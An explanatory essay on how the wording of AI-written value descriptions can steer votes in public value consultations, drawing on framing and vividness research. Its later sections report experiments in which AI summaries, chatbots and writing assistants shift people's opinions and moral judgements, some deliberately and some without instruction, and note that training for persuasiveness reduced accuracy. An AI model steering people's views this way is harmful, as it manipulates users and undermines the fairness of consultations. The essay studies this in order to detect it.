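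The beneficiaries named in a description deserve at least as much of an auditor's attention as the adjectives. YouGov found that 60% of respondents said the government gave too little to people who are homeless, while 22% said the same about immigrants. If a participant talks about "people who are broke" and the model illustrates this with one particular group, the choice of group may change the vote much more than any choice between "welfare" and "assistance".

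### Gains and losses

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of equivalence framing in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this version, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. The outcomes were identical, but only 22% chose the first programme.

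Fifty points is far more than an organiser should expect from this kind of change. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (*d* = 0.50). But the published studies showed signs that small experiments with weak results had gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

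Suppose support for a value follows a normal curve and 50% of voters endorse it under one wording. An effect of 0.50 would raise endorsement to about 69%, and an effect of 0.22 would raise it to about 59%. If 80% already endorsed the value, an effect of 0.22 would raise endorsement only to about 86%, because fewer voters are close to changing their answer.

This is the closest thing in survey psychology to evidence about votes on values, since every experiment concerned a moral judgement. But the match is imperfect, because more than four-fifths of the comparisons used the disease problem or a modified version of it, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. A vote on whether a chatbot should tell people what they can claim involves no gamble. McDonald and colleagues found a similar effect in scenarios where no lives were at risk (0.43, against 0.51 where lives were at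 risk), but in only 25 comparisons.

When value descriptions mention consequences, they usually frame them as gains or losses. "People who know what they can claim can keep their homes" and "people who don't know what they can claim can lose their homes" make nearly the same point. A model that describes one value by the homes people keep and a rival value by the homes people lose has treated the two unequally, even if each sentence is fair to its source.

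### Reasons and moral reframing

The participant in the example said she held her view because people are entitled to the help and because helping them early is cheaper. A description that mentions only one of these reasons is an emphasis frame. Describing only the entitlement would probably appeal to different voters than describing only the saving.

*Moral reframing* means deliberately arguing for a position from the audience's values instead of one's own. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that an argument for environmental protection based on purity, a moral concern more common among American conservatives, largely closed the gap between conservatives' and liberals' environmental attitudes. In 2015, they reported that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading an argument based on patriotism than one based on fairness.

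A language model can do the same thing without being asked, by adding the reason that usually accompanies a value in its training text. If the participant never gave that reason, the description misstates what she said. If she gave several reasons and the model kept only one, the description may be accurate but incomplete, and still steer the vote.

Moral reframing is also easy to miss in a national total. Suppose a description based on entitlement gains 10 points of support among liberals and loses 10 among conservatives, compared with one based on saving money. If the two groups are the same size, overall endorsement stays the same. But We the People adopted statements that won approval in two-thirds of congressional districts, and districts differ in their politics. Under such a rule, a change in who supports a description can decide whether it passes, even if the total stays the same.

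Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on framing in politics and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The behaviour result offers little reassurance here, because endorsing a description takes almost no effort and is much more like answering an attitude question than attending a protest.

Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing effects were small when people encountered competing frames. Dennis Chong and James Druckman had studied this in 2007, with experiments on limits to urban growth and on a hate group's right to hold a rally. When people heard equally strong arguments from both sides, their effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument had more influence than a weak one, no matter how often people heard the weak one.

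Many consultations lack this protection. A value description typically comes only with a reason in its favor, and each story in Moral Graph Elicitation supports a single change of value. The larger effects that researchers find with a single frame are therefore more relevant here. Even when two descriptions compete, the model writes both and may give one a better argument.

Strong prior opinions also limit framing. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment conducted during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to arguments and party cues by moving further towards the side they already favoured, whichever side the argument supported. The wording of a description may therefore matter less when it is obviously about abortion or immigration. It may matter more for a card called "Epistemic Humility", since few people have spent years defending a position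 on it.

### From policy questions to values

Nearly all of these experiments asked about policies, spending, institutions or rescue programmes. Votes on values could be less sensitive to wording, because people may hold their values more firmly than their opinions on the budget, and because endorsement is often so high that it has little room to rise. They could also be more sensitive, because a value description is abstract, it usually comes from a stranger, and voters can't check it against facts.

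A reasonable first guess is that a single change between two faithful wordings shifts endorsement by zero to about 10 points. The corrected estimate from McDonald and colleagues falls within that range when endorsement is around 50%. A name with a bad reputation could shift endorsement much more, as "welfare" did in 1985. The direction and size of these effects vary so much between questions that an organiser can't use a published average to correct her own results, though she can use it to decide which margins of victory to distrust.

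### When a frame carries information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued for two decades that voters are often not making an error when framing affects their answers, because people always receive a fact in words that a speaker chose, and that choice can be informative.

The argument in Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, takes one step of probability. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener. If speakers are more likely to use wording A when C is true than when it is false, then C is more likely to be true when a speaker uses A than when she uses B:

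if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others, and the death rate for the rest. A patient who hears "85% survive" can infer a 67% chance that the treatment is better than usual, while one who hears "15% die" can infer only a 25% chance. The two sentences are logically equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie would say they are not *information equivalent*, and a sensible patient would respond to them differently. Sher and McKenzie call this process *information leakage*.

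*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) showed that such inferences can produce a framing effect on their own. Students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team. Those who read that a player "made 40% of his shots" rated his value at 4.9 out of 10, and those who read that he "missed 60%" rated it at 3.4. Other students read one of the two sentences and estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes. They guessed 42% after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed".

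Leong and colleagues then passed each estimate to a new student, along with a description of the player that gave both figures. These students all read the same description, but those who received an estimate from a "made" student rated the player at 5.5, and those who received one from a "missed" student rated him at 4.5. In a second experiment, framing had less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew how well players shoot.

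Voters in a consultation can also draw inferences from wording. Sher and McKenzie (2006) found that describing something positively can implicitly recommend it, because speakers tend to describe things they like in positive terms. A negative description can suggest that something is wrong. A voter who reads "don't leave them unaware of the help they can claim" may conclude that chatbots currently do leave people unaware.

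People also take the speaker's motives into account. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker was a competitor instead of a collaborator. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording reduced the effect only occasionally. So a note explaining that software chose the words might not stop voters from reading a recommendation into them.

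Information leakage can't explain every framing effect. In the disease problem, both programmes get the same frame, and nobody has shown what information the choice of "saved" or "die" would give people in favour of either programme. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, concede this point and offer a second defence: people's preferences are often incomplete. A voter might give generosity between two and three times the weight of thrift. That settles some choices, but it doesn't settle whether she should give up two and a half units of thrift for one unit of generosity. If she accepts that trade under one description and rejects it under another, she hasn't acted against anything she believes.

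In one experiment, McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of the participants thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of wording, and reading arguments for or against this view made no significant difference.

These defences clear the voters of error, but the wording may still have steered the consultation's result. The wording effect defined earlier is the same size whether voters were careless or reasoned well, and calling it steering needn't imply that anyone made a mistake. The organiser has to find out whether the voters' inference was true. If the participant complained that chatbots keep people in the dark, "don't leave them unaware" conveys part of what she meant, and the plain version is less faithful. If the model simply tends to use such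 phrasing, voters drew a reasonable conclusion from wording that gave them no information about her view, and the votes gained this way are due to steering.

When voters' preferences are incomplete, so that they have no settled ranking of generosity and thrift, better wording won't reveal one. If generosity then comes first under one faithful pair of descriptions and thrift comes first under another, the organiser has no good reason to keep looking for a neutral pair that shows which value really won. She would do better to report that the vote didn't rank either value above the other.

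## How vivid detail and chosen examples change judgements

A model can make a description easier to picture without changing its frame. The plain description of the benefits value read, "When people are short of money, tell them what help they can claim, and don't lecture them." A more vivid version might begin, "When someone is feeding their last coins into the electricity meter". The model could also add an example to the plain version: "For example, tell a father who has just lost his job that he can get help with the rent."

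Researchers have looked for effects of vivid details like the meter and the father since the 1970s and have often found them small or missing, although most people would expect such details to win votes. Examples can also affect what people take a value to cover.

### Vivid wording

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people more than dull information. Their definition of vividness also included closeness to the reader in time or space. Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all".

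Taylor and Thompson later helped to run two experiments that may explain why people still believe vivid writing is more persuasive. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more than the dull ones did. So if an organiser asks her colleagues which of two descriptions would win more votes, their answers may reflect only what they believe about vivid writing.

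Vividness can even backfire. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, found that when people came across messages on two social issues seemingly by chance, the vivid ones were less memorable and less persuasive than the dull ones. The colourful language, picturesque examples and metaphors apparently distracted people from the main point. A voter who skims 30 value descriptions may read in much the same way, remembering the electricity meter but missing the part about lecturing.

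*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) gives the most favourable estimate, combining 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the estimates fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They treat this as confirming the result. The effect is still positive, but little more than half as large.

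Even 0.17 may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which tends to inflate an estimate. Their test for publication bias also came close to significance, although they concluded that such bias was unlikely.

Most of the experiments concerned advertising or health, and many added pictures or sound instead of changing the words. In five, the versions differed mainly in wording. The effect was between 0.26 and 0.33 in favour of the concrete version in three of these, −0.11 in a fourth with only 33 participants, and −0.46 in Frey and Eagly's. If half of all voters would endorse a dull description, an effect of 0.17 would raise the share to about 57%, and an effect of 0.31 to about 62%.

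Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, tried to explain why vividness sometimes helps, sometimes hurts and often does nothing. They proposed that vivid detail gives more weight to whatever it describes, so it helps when that material is favourable and hurts when it is unfavourable. Blondé and Girandola found some support for this, because vividness improved attitudes more when the topic was positive. Most value descriptions present something good, so vivid detail will probably help more often than it hurts. But people may respond differently to the same detail, as the electricity meter could remind one voter of hardship and another of careless spending.

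Blondé and Girandola also found larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, though only eight experiments allowed that comparison for attitudes. Memory should matter less in a consultation, because voters usually have the description in front of them when they answer.

### One person in need

The father who has lost his job resembles the single child on a charity poster. People tend to give more to one identified person than to a larger group described by statistics, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) asked people to donate after reading about either one hungry girl or millions of people short of food. People gave more to the girl. Telling people about this discrepancy reduced what they gave to the girl but did not increase what they gave to the others.

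The identifiable victim effect has not replicated well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the work in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no sign of the effect. At the upper end of their confidence interval, the choice of victim explained 0.3% of the variation in giving.

The effects reported in the wider literature are only slightly larger. In a signed peer review of another paper, Feldman summarises a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley, which combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05. An effect of that size would raise endorsement from 50% to about 54%. The three largest experiments found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias and put the average at 0.002, which would change a vote by less than a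 fifth of a percentage point.

These experiments mostly asked for money, and a vote costs nothing, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, an organiser has little reason to worry that a description mentions one person instead of many. She should pay more attention to who the person is. The father has children and had a job until recently, and the plain version mentions neither. Judging by YouGov's figures on homeless people and immigrants, changing the beneficiary can change the answer a great deal. If the model had chosen a man just out of prison, the example would be just as specific but might be much less popular.

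### A few cases against the numbers

Examples have a clearer effect on what people believe to be common. In 1994 Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt reported experiments with news stories that contained a general statement about public opinion and quotations from individuals. They varied how many of the quotations matched the general statement. The audience's estimates of what most people thought followed the quotations much more closely than the general statement, even though a handful of quotations is much weaker evidence.

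If an organiser prints quotations from three participants who liked a value beside its description, voters may think the value is popular, even if the page also reports that most participants disagreed with it. Some may then endorse the value because it seems popular.

It is less certain whether such cases also change people's own attitudes. Several of the experiments that Blondé and Girandola combined compared a testimonial, case history or anecdote with neutral, abstract or statistical information. The effects on attitudes ranged from −0.08 to 1.52. Testimonials had larger effects on intentions than other kinds of vivid material did, but only five experiments measured this. The range is too wide for an organiser to predict how the father's story will affect her vote, but she can avoid illustrating one value with a story like his and the rival value with a percentage.

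### How an example changes the use of a value

Voters who read an example of a value also learn something about where it applies. Psychologists call a concrete case of an abstract value an *instantiation*. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) tested whether a typical instantiation has different effects from an unusual one.

In one experiment, students listed reasons why equality matters when a company chooses a new vice president. For some students the candidates were a man and a woman, and for others a right-handed person and a left-handed person. In a separate survey, nearly everyone had called both kinds of discrimination unacceptable, but people saw sex discrimination as more typical. A control group listed reasons for liking a favourite drink. All the students then rated the importance of equality and, in what looked like an unrelated study,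 divided points between their own team and another, with an incentive to favour their own. A score of 0 meant equal shares, and 72 meant the greatest possible favouritism.

In a second experiment, school students only read a story about job interviews. In one version a cobbled floor made things hard for women in heels, and in the other the position of the lectern made things hard for left-handed candidates. The control group read no story.

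| Average favouritism | Typical example | Unusual example | No example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing reasons (90 students) | 34 | 54 | 55 |
| Reading a story (60 students) | 13 | 30 | 43 |

The typical example made people treat strangers more fairly in a situation unrelated to sex or handedness. The unusual example had no clear effect. Two further experiments, one using different examples, gave the same result. Maio and colleagues concluded that a typical example makes people more likely to apply the value in the next situation they meet.

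The example did not significantly change how important people said equality was. This is only mildly reassuring for anyone counting endorsements, because the groups were small. In the first experiment, the typical group's average rating was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the unusual group's. A difference that large would matter in a vote, but 30 people per group are too few to distinguish it from chance. In the second experiment, the gap almost disappeared.

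So two descriptions of equality could draw equal endorsement, making the measured wording effect zero, and still have different consequences. The officials who turn the result into policy might apply equality broadly after reading one description and narrowly after reading the other. Maio and colleagues tested students, not officials, but their result does not depend on the participants being students.

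The typical examples of a value depend partly on where people live. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values matter. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity, 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. Examples also varied a lot within each country. Across 23 values, only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom occurred to at least half of the participants, and none did in India.

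Students could usually tell which value an example was meant to illustrate, even when the example was unfamiliar. In a second study, Hanel and colleagues showed Brazilian and British students examples and asked which value each one promoted. The British students matched 110 of 137 examples to the intended value, and the Brazilians 94 of 138. But some examples were badly misread. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British students chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline. If a model used that phrase to illustrate freedom in a consultation covering both countries, many Brazilians would be voting on self-discipline instead.

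An example can also create disagreement about a value that people share. Hanel and colleagues cite research showing that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. Within Turkey, people who valued equality more were slightly less likely to endorse gender equality. Yet a model trained largely on English text would probably give gender equality as its first example of equality.

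Political examples carry a similar risk. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes research in which the link between people's values and their left-right political position reversed in post-communist countries. An illustration that attracts traditionalists in one country could put them off in another. This is a practical problem for CoVal, which collected ratings in 19 countries.

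### Agreement on principles and division over cases

A description can also be too general to reveal a disagreement. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, asked people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, about democratic principles and then about specific applications of them. Well over 90% agreed with general statements, for example that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. According to *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, this agreement held across education, income, age, sex and party.

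People disagreed about specific applications. Fewer than half would have allowed an admitted communist to give a speech in their city in favour of communism, so at least four in ten must have accepted the general freedom but rejected this use of it. About half would have let only well-informed people vote in a city referendum, although nearly everyone had said that all citizens should have an equal chance to influence government policy.

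The benefits value, for example, could be described as "Tell people what help they are entitled to" or as "Tell people what help they are entitled to, including people who have just left prison." The two are logically equivalent, because the first already covers former prisoners. But some voters who endorse the first have not thought about former prisoners and would object if they did. If 92% of voters endorsed the first description and 65% endorsed the second, a rival value with 80% endorsement would lose to the first and beat the second.

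When people aren't reminded of a hard case, 92% accept the principle, and 65% still accept it when they are. An organiser who wants a chatbot to follow the value needs to know the second figure as well, because former prisoners will use the chatbot. If the participant mentioned prison herself, a description that omits it leaves out the part most likely to cause an argument, but if she didn't, a description that includes it introduces a point of dispute she hadn't raised.

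The high agreement in We the People and some of the agreement in Moral Graph Elicitation fit the same pattern. Klingefjord and colleagues asked about abortion and got cards about conscience, reflection and wise mentors, which people on both sides could accept. But Prothro and Grigg's respondents also agreed on general principles, then disagreed when asked about a communist. Similarly, two people can endorse the same card about conscience and still want ChatGPT to give opposite answers to the girl asking about abortion.

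### The discipline and curiosity cards

Two cards from Moral Graph Elicitation show how these differences look in practice. They come from the homework scenario. In the context "When motivation is an issue", participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". Klingefjord and colleagues print both cards:

| Part of the card | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
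| Summary | ChatGPT should "inspire and instill discipline" | ChatGPT should "spark genuine curiosity in the user" and help the user spark it in others |
| First item | "Examples of discipline that can inspire the user" | "Moments when the user's eyes light up with interest" |
| Second item | "Role models that embody discipline" | "Signs of genuine curiosity in the user" |
| Third item | "Strategies for instilling discipline" | "Opportunities to guide the user towards their passions" |
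| Fourth item | "Sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions" | (none) |

Only the curiosity card describes something a voter can picture. Its image of eyes lighting up is concrete, emotional and close at hand, so it meets every part of Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness. The words "igniting" and "spark" add a fire metaphor. The discipline card is built from abstract nouns, and all four of its items contain the word "discipline" or "disciplined", so a voter doesn't learn what discipline looks like.

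Neither card contains an exemplar. The discipline card mentions examples and role models but doesn't give any, and the eyes in the other card aren't those of a particular user. The cards therefore differ mainly in vividness.

The wording also gives the user different roles. "Instilling" is something ChatGPT does to a person, while the curiosity card has it guide people towards passions they already have. "Strategies for instilling discipline" also sounds like one of the practical considerations that a values card should leave out. Someone who really values discipline might have talked about keeping a promise to herself, or about the freedom of being able to finish things.

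The cards differ partly in content. The user in this scenario is the parent, but the homework is the child's. Under the curiosity card, the user should be able to pass curiosity on to others, which is what the parent needs. Read literally, the discipline card would have ChatGPT discipline the parent. Voters could reasonably have preferred the curiosity card for that reason alone.

An organiser could remove the difference in vividness by writing both cards plainly or both vividly. In the rewrites below, the titles are "Discipline" and "Curiosity". The summaries are "Help the user become more disciplined" and "Help the user become more curious, and help them pass it on". The second summary keeps its extra clause because passing curiosity on is part of the value. The discipline card's examples and role models share one item, so that both lists have three.

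| Item | Discipline | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 | Examples and role models of discipline | Times when the user shows interest |
| Plain 2 | Ways to build discipline | Signs that the user's curiosity is genuine |
| Plain 3 | The sense of achievement that follows disciplined work | Ways to guide the user towards their strongest interests |
| Vivid 1 | People who get up at six to practise before work | Moments when the user's eyes light up |
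| Vivid 2 | Ways to keep the user at the desk until the page is full | One more question from a user who already has the answer |
| Vivid 3 | The moment when the user puts down the pen and knows the job is done | Chances to lead the user to the subject they can't stop talking about |

Each vivid item contains one image and no promise that the user's life will improve. The match is still imperfect, because getting up at six sounds less pleasant than asking another question. That may be a real difference between discipline and curiosity, in which case a rewrite that hid it would be less faithful. The image also narrows the value, since many disciplined people get up later than six. People who hold each value would have to confirm that the new card still expresses it.

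Everyone who judged this pair saw the same two cards, so the published data cannot show whether the wording caused curiosity to win. A split-ballot experiment with the rewrites could test this.

If one vivid phrase has an effect of about 0.17, it could have decided this pair only if the vote was very close, and the paper doesn't report the vote count. But voters saw more than one vivid phrase. The narrator of the accompanying story says "my eyes lit up", which repeats the curiosity card's best image just before the vote.

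## What experiments with AI-written text show

The best evidence on steering by wording would come from a split-ballot experiment on AI-written value descriptions, such as the plain and vivid discipline cards. No such experiment has been found. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* points to a wider gap: researchers know that people's opinions can shift when they use AI themselves, but have paid less attention to AI that carries messages between people, as it does when it writes a value description.

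An organiser therefore has to reason from experiments on other kinds of AI text. In the most similar ones, people read a short text written by a model and then gave their opinion, much as voters in a consultation do.

### Short summaries

Search engines now often put an AI summary among their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether these summaries affect opinions. Each of 2,004 American adults saw one mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results that described benefits, four that described harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of the results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw only the results.

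People's attitudes moved in the direction of the summaries, even though the summaries added no facts. On a six-point scale, a benefit summary raised attitudes by 0.38 points and a harm summary lowered them by 0.40, about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Intentions, such as whether to drink raw milk, and views on regulation moved clearly only after a harm summary. Participants answered straight after reading, and half of them finished within about four and a half minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

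For an organiser choosing between two wordings, the gap between the two summaries matters more than the gap between either one and no summary. The gap between the two is about half a standard deviation. If 50% of people would approve of raw milk without a summary, about 60% would approve after the benefit summary and 39% after the harm summary. But each summary left out one side of what the page said. If a participant had said that raw milk is good for the gut but dangerous for small children, either summary would misstate her view. Approval should differ by much less than 20 points between two faithful descriptions.

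In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which came in three versions. For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher, without asking for a slant. For the other two, they told it to adopt liberal or conservative opinions.

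After reading each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default AI summaries and 3.67 after the deliberately liberal ones. The table converts the results of both experiments into endorsement rates, assuming a normal curve and 50% support in the comparison group.

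| Text | Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-only search summary | No summary | 0.25 | 60% |
| Harm-only search summary | No summary | −0.27 | 39% |
| Default history summary | Wikipedia | 0.14 | 56% |
| Liberal history summary | Wikipedia | 0.28 | 61% |
| Conservative history summary | Wikipedia | −0.13 | 45% |

Of the available evidence, the third row comes closest to an estimate of accidental steering. GPT-4o had no instruction to persuade, but its summaries still moved opinion half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did.

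However, the 6-point estimate is shaky, and the true effect could easily be smaller. The Wikipedia and AI summaries may have differed in which facts they included, so the effect can't be attributed to wording alone. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none.

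The direction of the slant may matter more to an organiser than its size, because a consistent lean would help the same kind of value every time, while random choices of emphasis would help some values and hurt others. GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

### What people read first

Some organisers publish participants' own words beside the AI text. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on 278 people, using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. The people in the study imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or four reviews, and a third time after reading the other.

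When people read the summary before the reviews, it moved their attitudes 0.89 points in its own direction on a five-point scale, compared with 0.39 points when they read it afterward. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and people sided with them when the two conflicted. So a voter may still correct her first impression from a description if she then reads the source statement.

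Negative summaries influenced attitudes much more than positive ones. The paper's estimates imply that a negative summary placed first moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by 0.3. The product descriptions had probably already made a good impression, which left less room for positive summaries to improve attitudes.

Wang and colleagues made the negative summaries by reversing judgements, for example by changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up". This changes what the summary claims about the product, so the sizes of these effects are no guide to the effect of wording, although the effect of order may still apply to faithful texts. Xu and colleagues found a weaker order effect. Harm summaries lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points when placed at the top of the results page instead of the middle, but position made no clear difference for benefit summaries, or for intentions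 and views on regulation. Perhaps first impressions lasted better in the shopping experiment because participants had to commit to a rating before reading on.

Organisers should also be careful with vote totals. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One kind gave the percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed, and it made people conform more to the majority than the comments alone did. The other kind, written in prose, made polarised discussions look balanced, and readers then changed their opinions less. An organiser who prints "81% agreed" beside a description while the vote is still open risks pushing voters towards the majority. Using a model to combine the views of two opposed groups into one description risks an effect like that of the prose summaries.

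### Conversations that shift priorities

The experiments so far measured attitudes to food, strikes and cameras, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise someone with a dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After writing their advice, participants rated how much they resembled people with various priorities. Each participant did this three times, with a new dilemma and new questions each time.

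150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their second piece of advice. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Conversations with all three models still shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the control group. It came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers success and status, while people's raw ratings for concern about others hardly changed.

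The effect had gone by the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes to work through without AI.

The control group's 50 members also read AI text, a fixed passage of about 350 words that a model had combined from the output of the same three systems. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having a conversation instead of only reading, including any effect of the nearly four extra minutes the conversations took. Most people who vote on value descriptions only read them, so they resemble the control group. That group's priorities moved about a third as far as those of the people who had conversations, and in a different direction. We can't say whether the passage contributed to that movement, because every group read AI text.

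These results are more directly relevant to the interview in Moral Graph Elicitation. Rahman and colleagues warn that values recorded right after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation made prominent. If an interview made personal success more prominent, more cards would mention it, and each card could still match its transcript perfectly. The same participants also judge the stories a few minutes later, when any shift may not have worn off.

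### Chatbots that argue about morals

A conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade may have longer-lasting effects, but the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they talked with a neutral chatbot about non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

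Among everyone who returned two weeks later, ratings in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 right after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strictness cases, which only 26 people had, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the neutral cases hardly changed.

The paper reports immediate changes of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, but these are measured against people's own earlier answers, not against the control cases. Some of the change could also have occurred without the chatbot, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and this chatbot always argued towards the middle. The neutral cases mixed high and low ratings, so any such drift would largely cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so the size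 of the lasting effect remains very uncertain.

Advice given without an argument can also change people's judgments substantially. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read ChatGPT's advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. The analysis covered the 1,269 participants who could later identify both the advice and its source.

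| ChatGPT's advice | Say pushing is right, with an argument | Say pushing is right, without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push him | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push him | 27% | 23% |

Including an argument with the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and find reasons for it afterwards. Every group received advice, so the 43-point and 54-point gaps are differences between opposite recommendations. Most people in other studies say that pushing the stranger is wrong, which suggests that the advice in favour of pushing accounts for most of each gap.

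A value description on its own contains no recommendation, so it should have far less influence than this. But some wording comes close to a recommendation, such as a title with the word "mature" or "wise". Removing the supporting reasons from such a description but keeping the title might change its influence very little.

### Text that is meant to persuade

AI models can change people's opinions when they openly argue for a position. In 2025 Hui Bai and colleagues reported three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written arguments changed opinions on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons about as much as arguments by ordinary people did. In the same year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Further training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions raised it by up to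 27%. When these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Those results are a warning for anyone who trains a model to win approval, as Tessler and colleagues did with the Habermas Machine. They apply less to a model that an organiser has only asked to summarise what someone said. Still, a text can persuade people without looking like an argument. Shu and colleagues point out that their history summaries had effects similar in size to those in earlier research on AI persuasion.

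Writing with a biased model can also change the writer's mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant shifted both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 people, and the writers' own answers in a later survey.

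Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments involving 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. As people wrote, the assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that people's attitudes moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. The same suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text.

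People who vote on a finished description only read it, so it may influence them less than it influences the participant whose value it describes. If she answers a model's questions, reads its draft of her card and edits a few words, she is writing with an assistant, and that process may bring her closer to the model's version. Her approval is then slightly weaker evidence that the card describes her value accurately. This is one more reason to be cautious about the finding that 95% of participants in Moral Graph Elicitation felt their cards represented them well.

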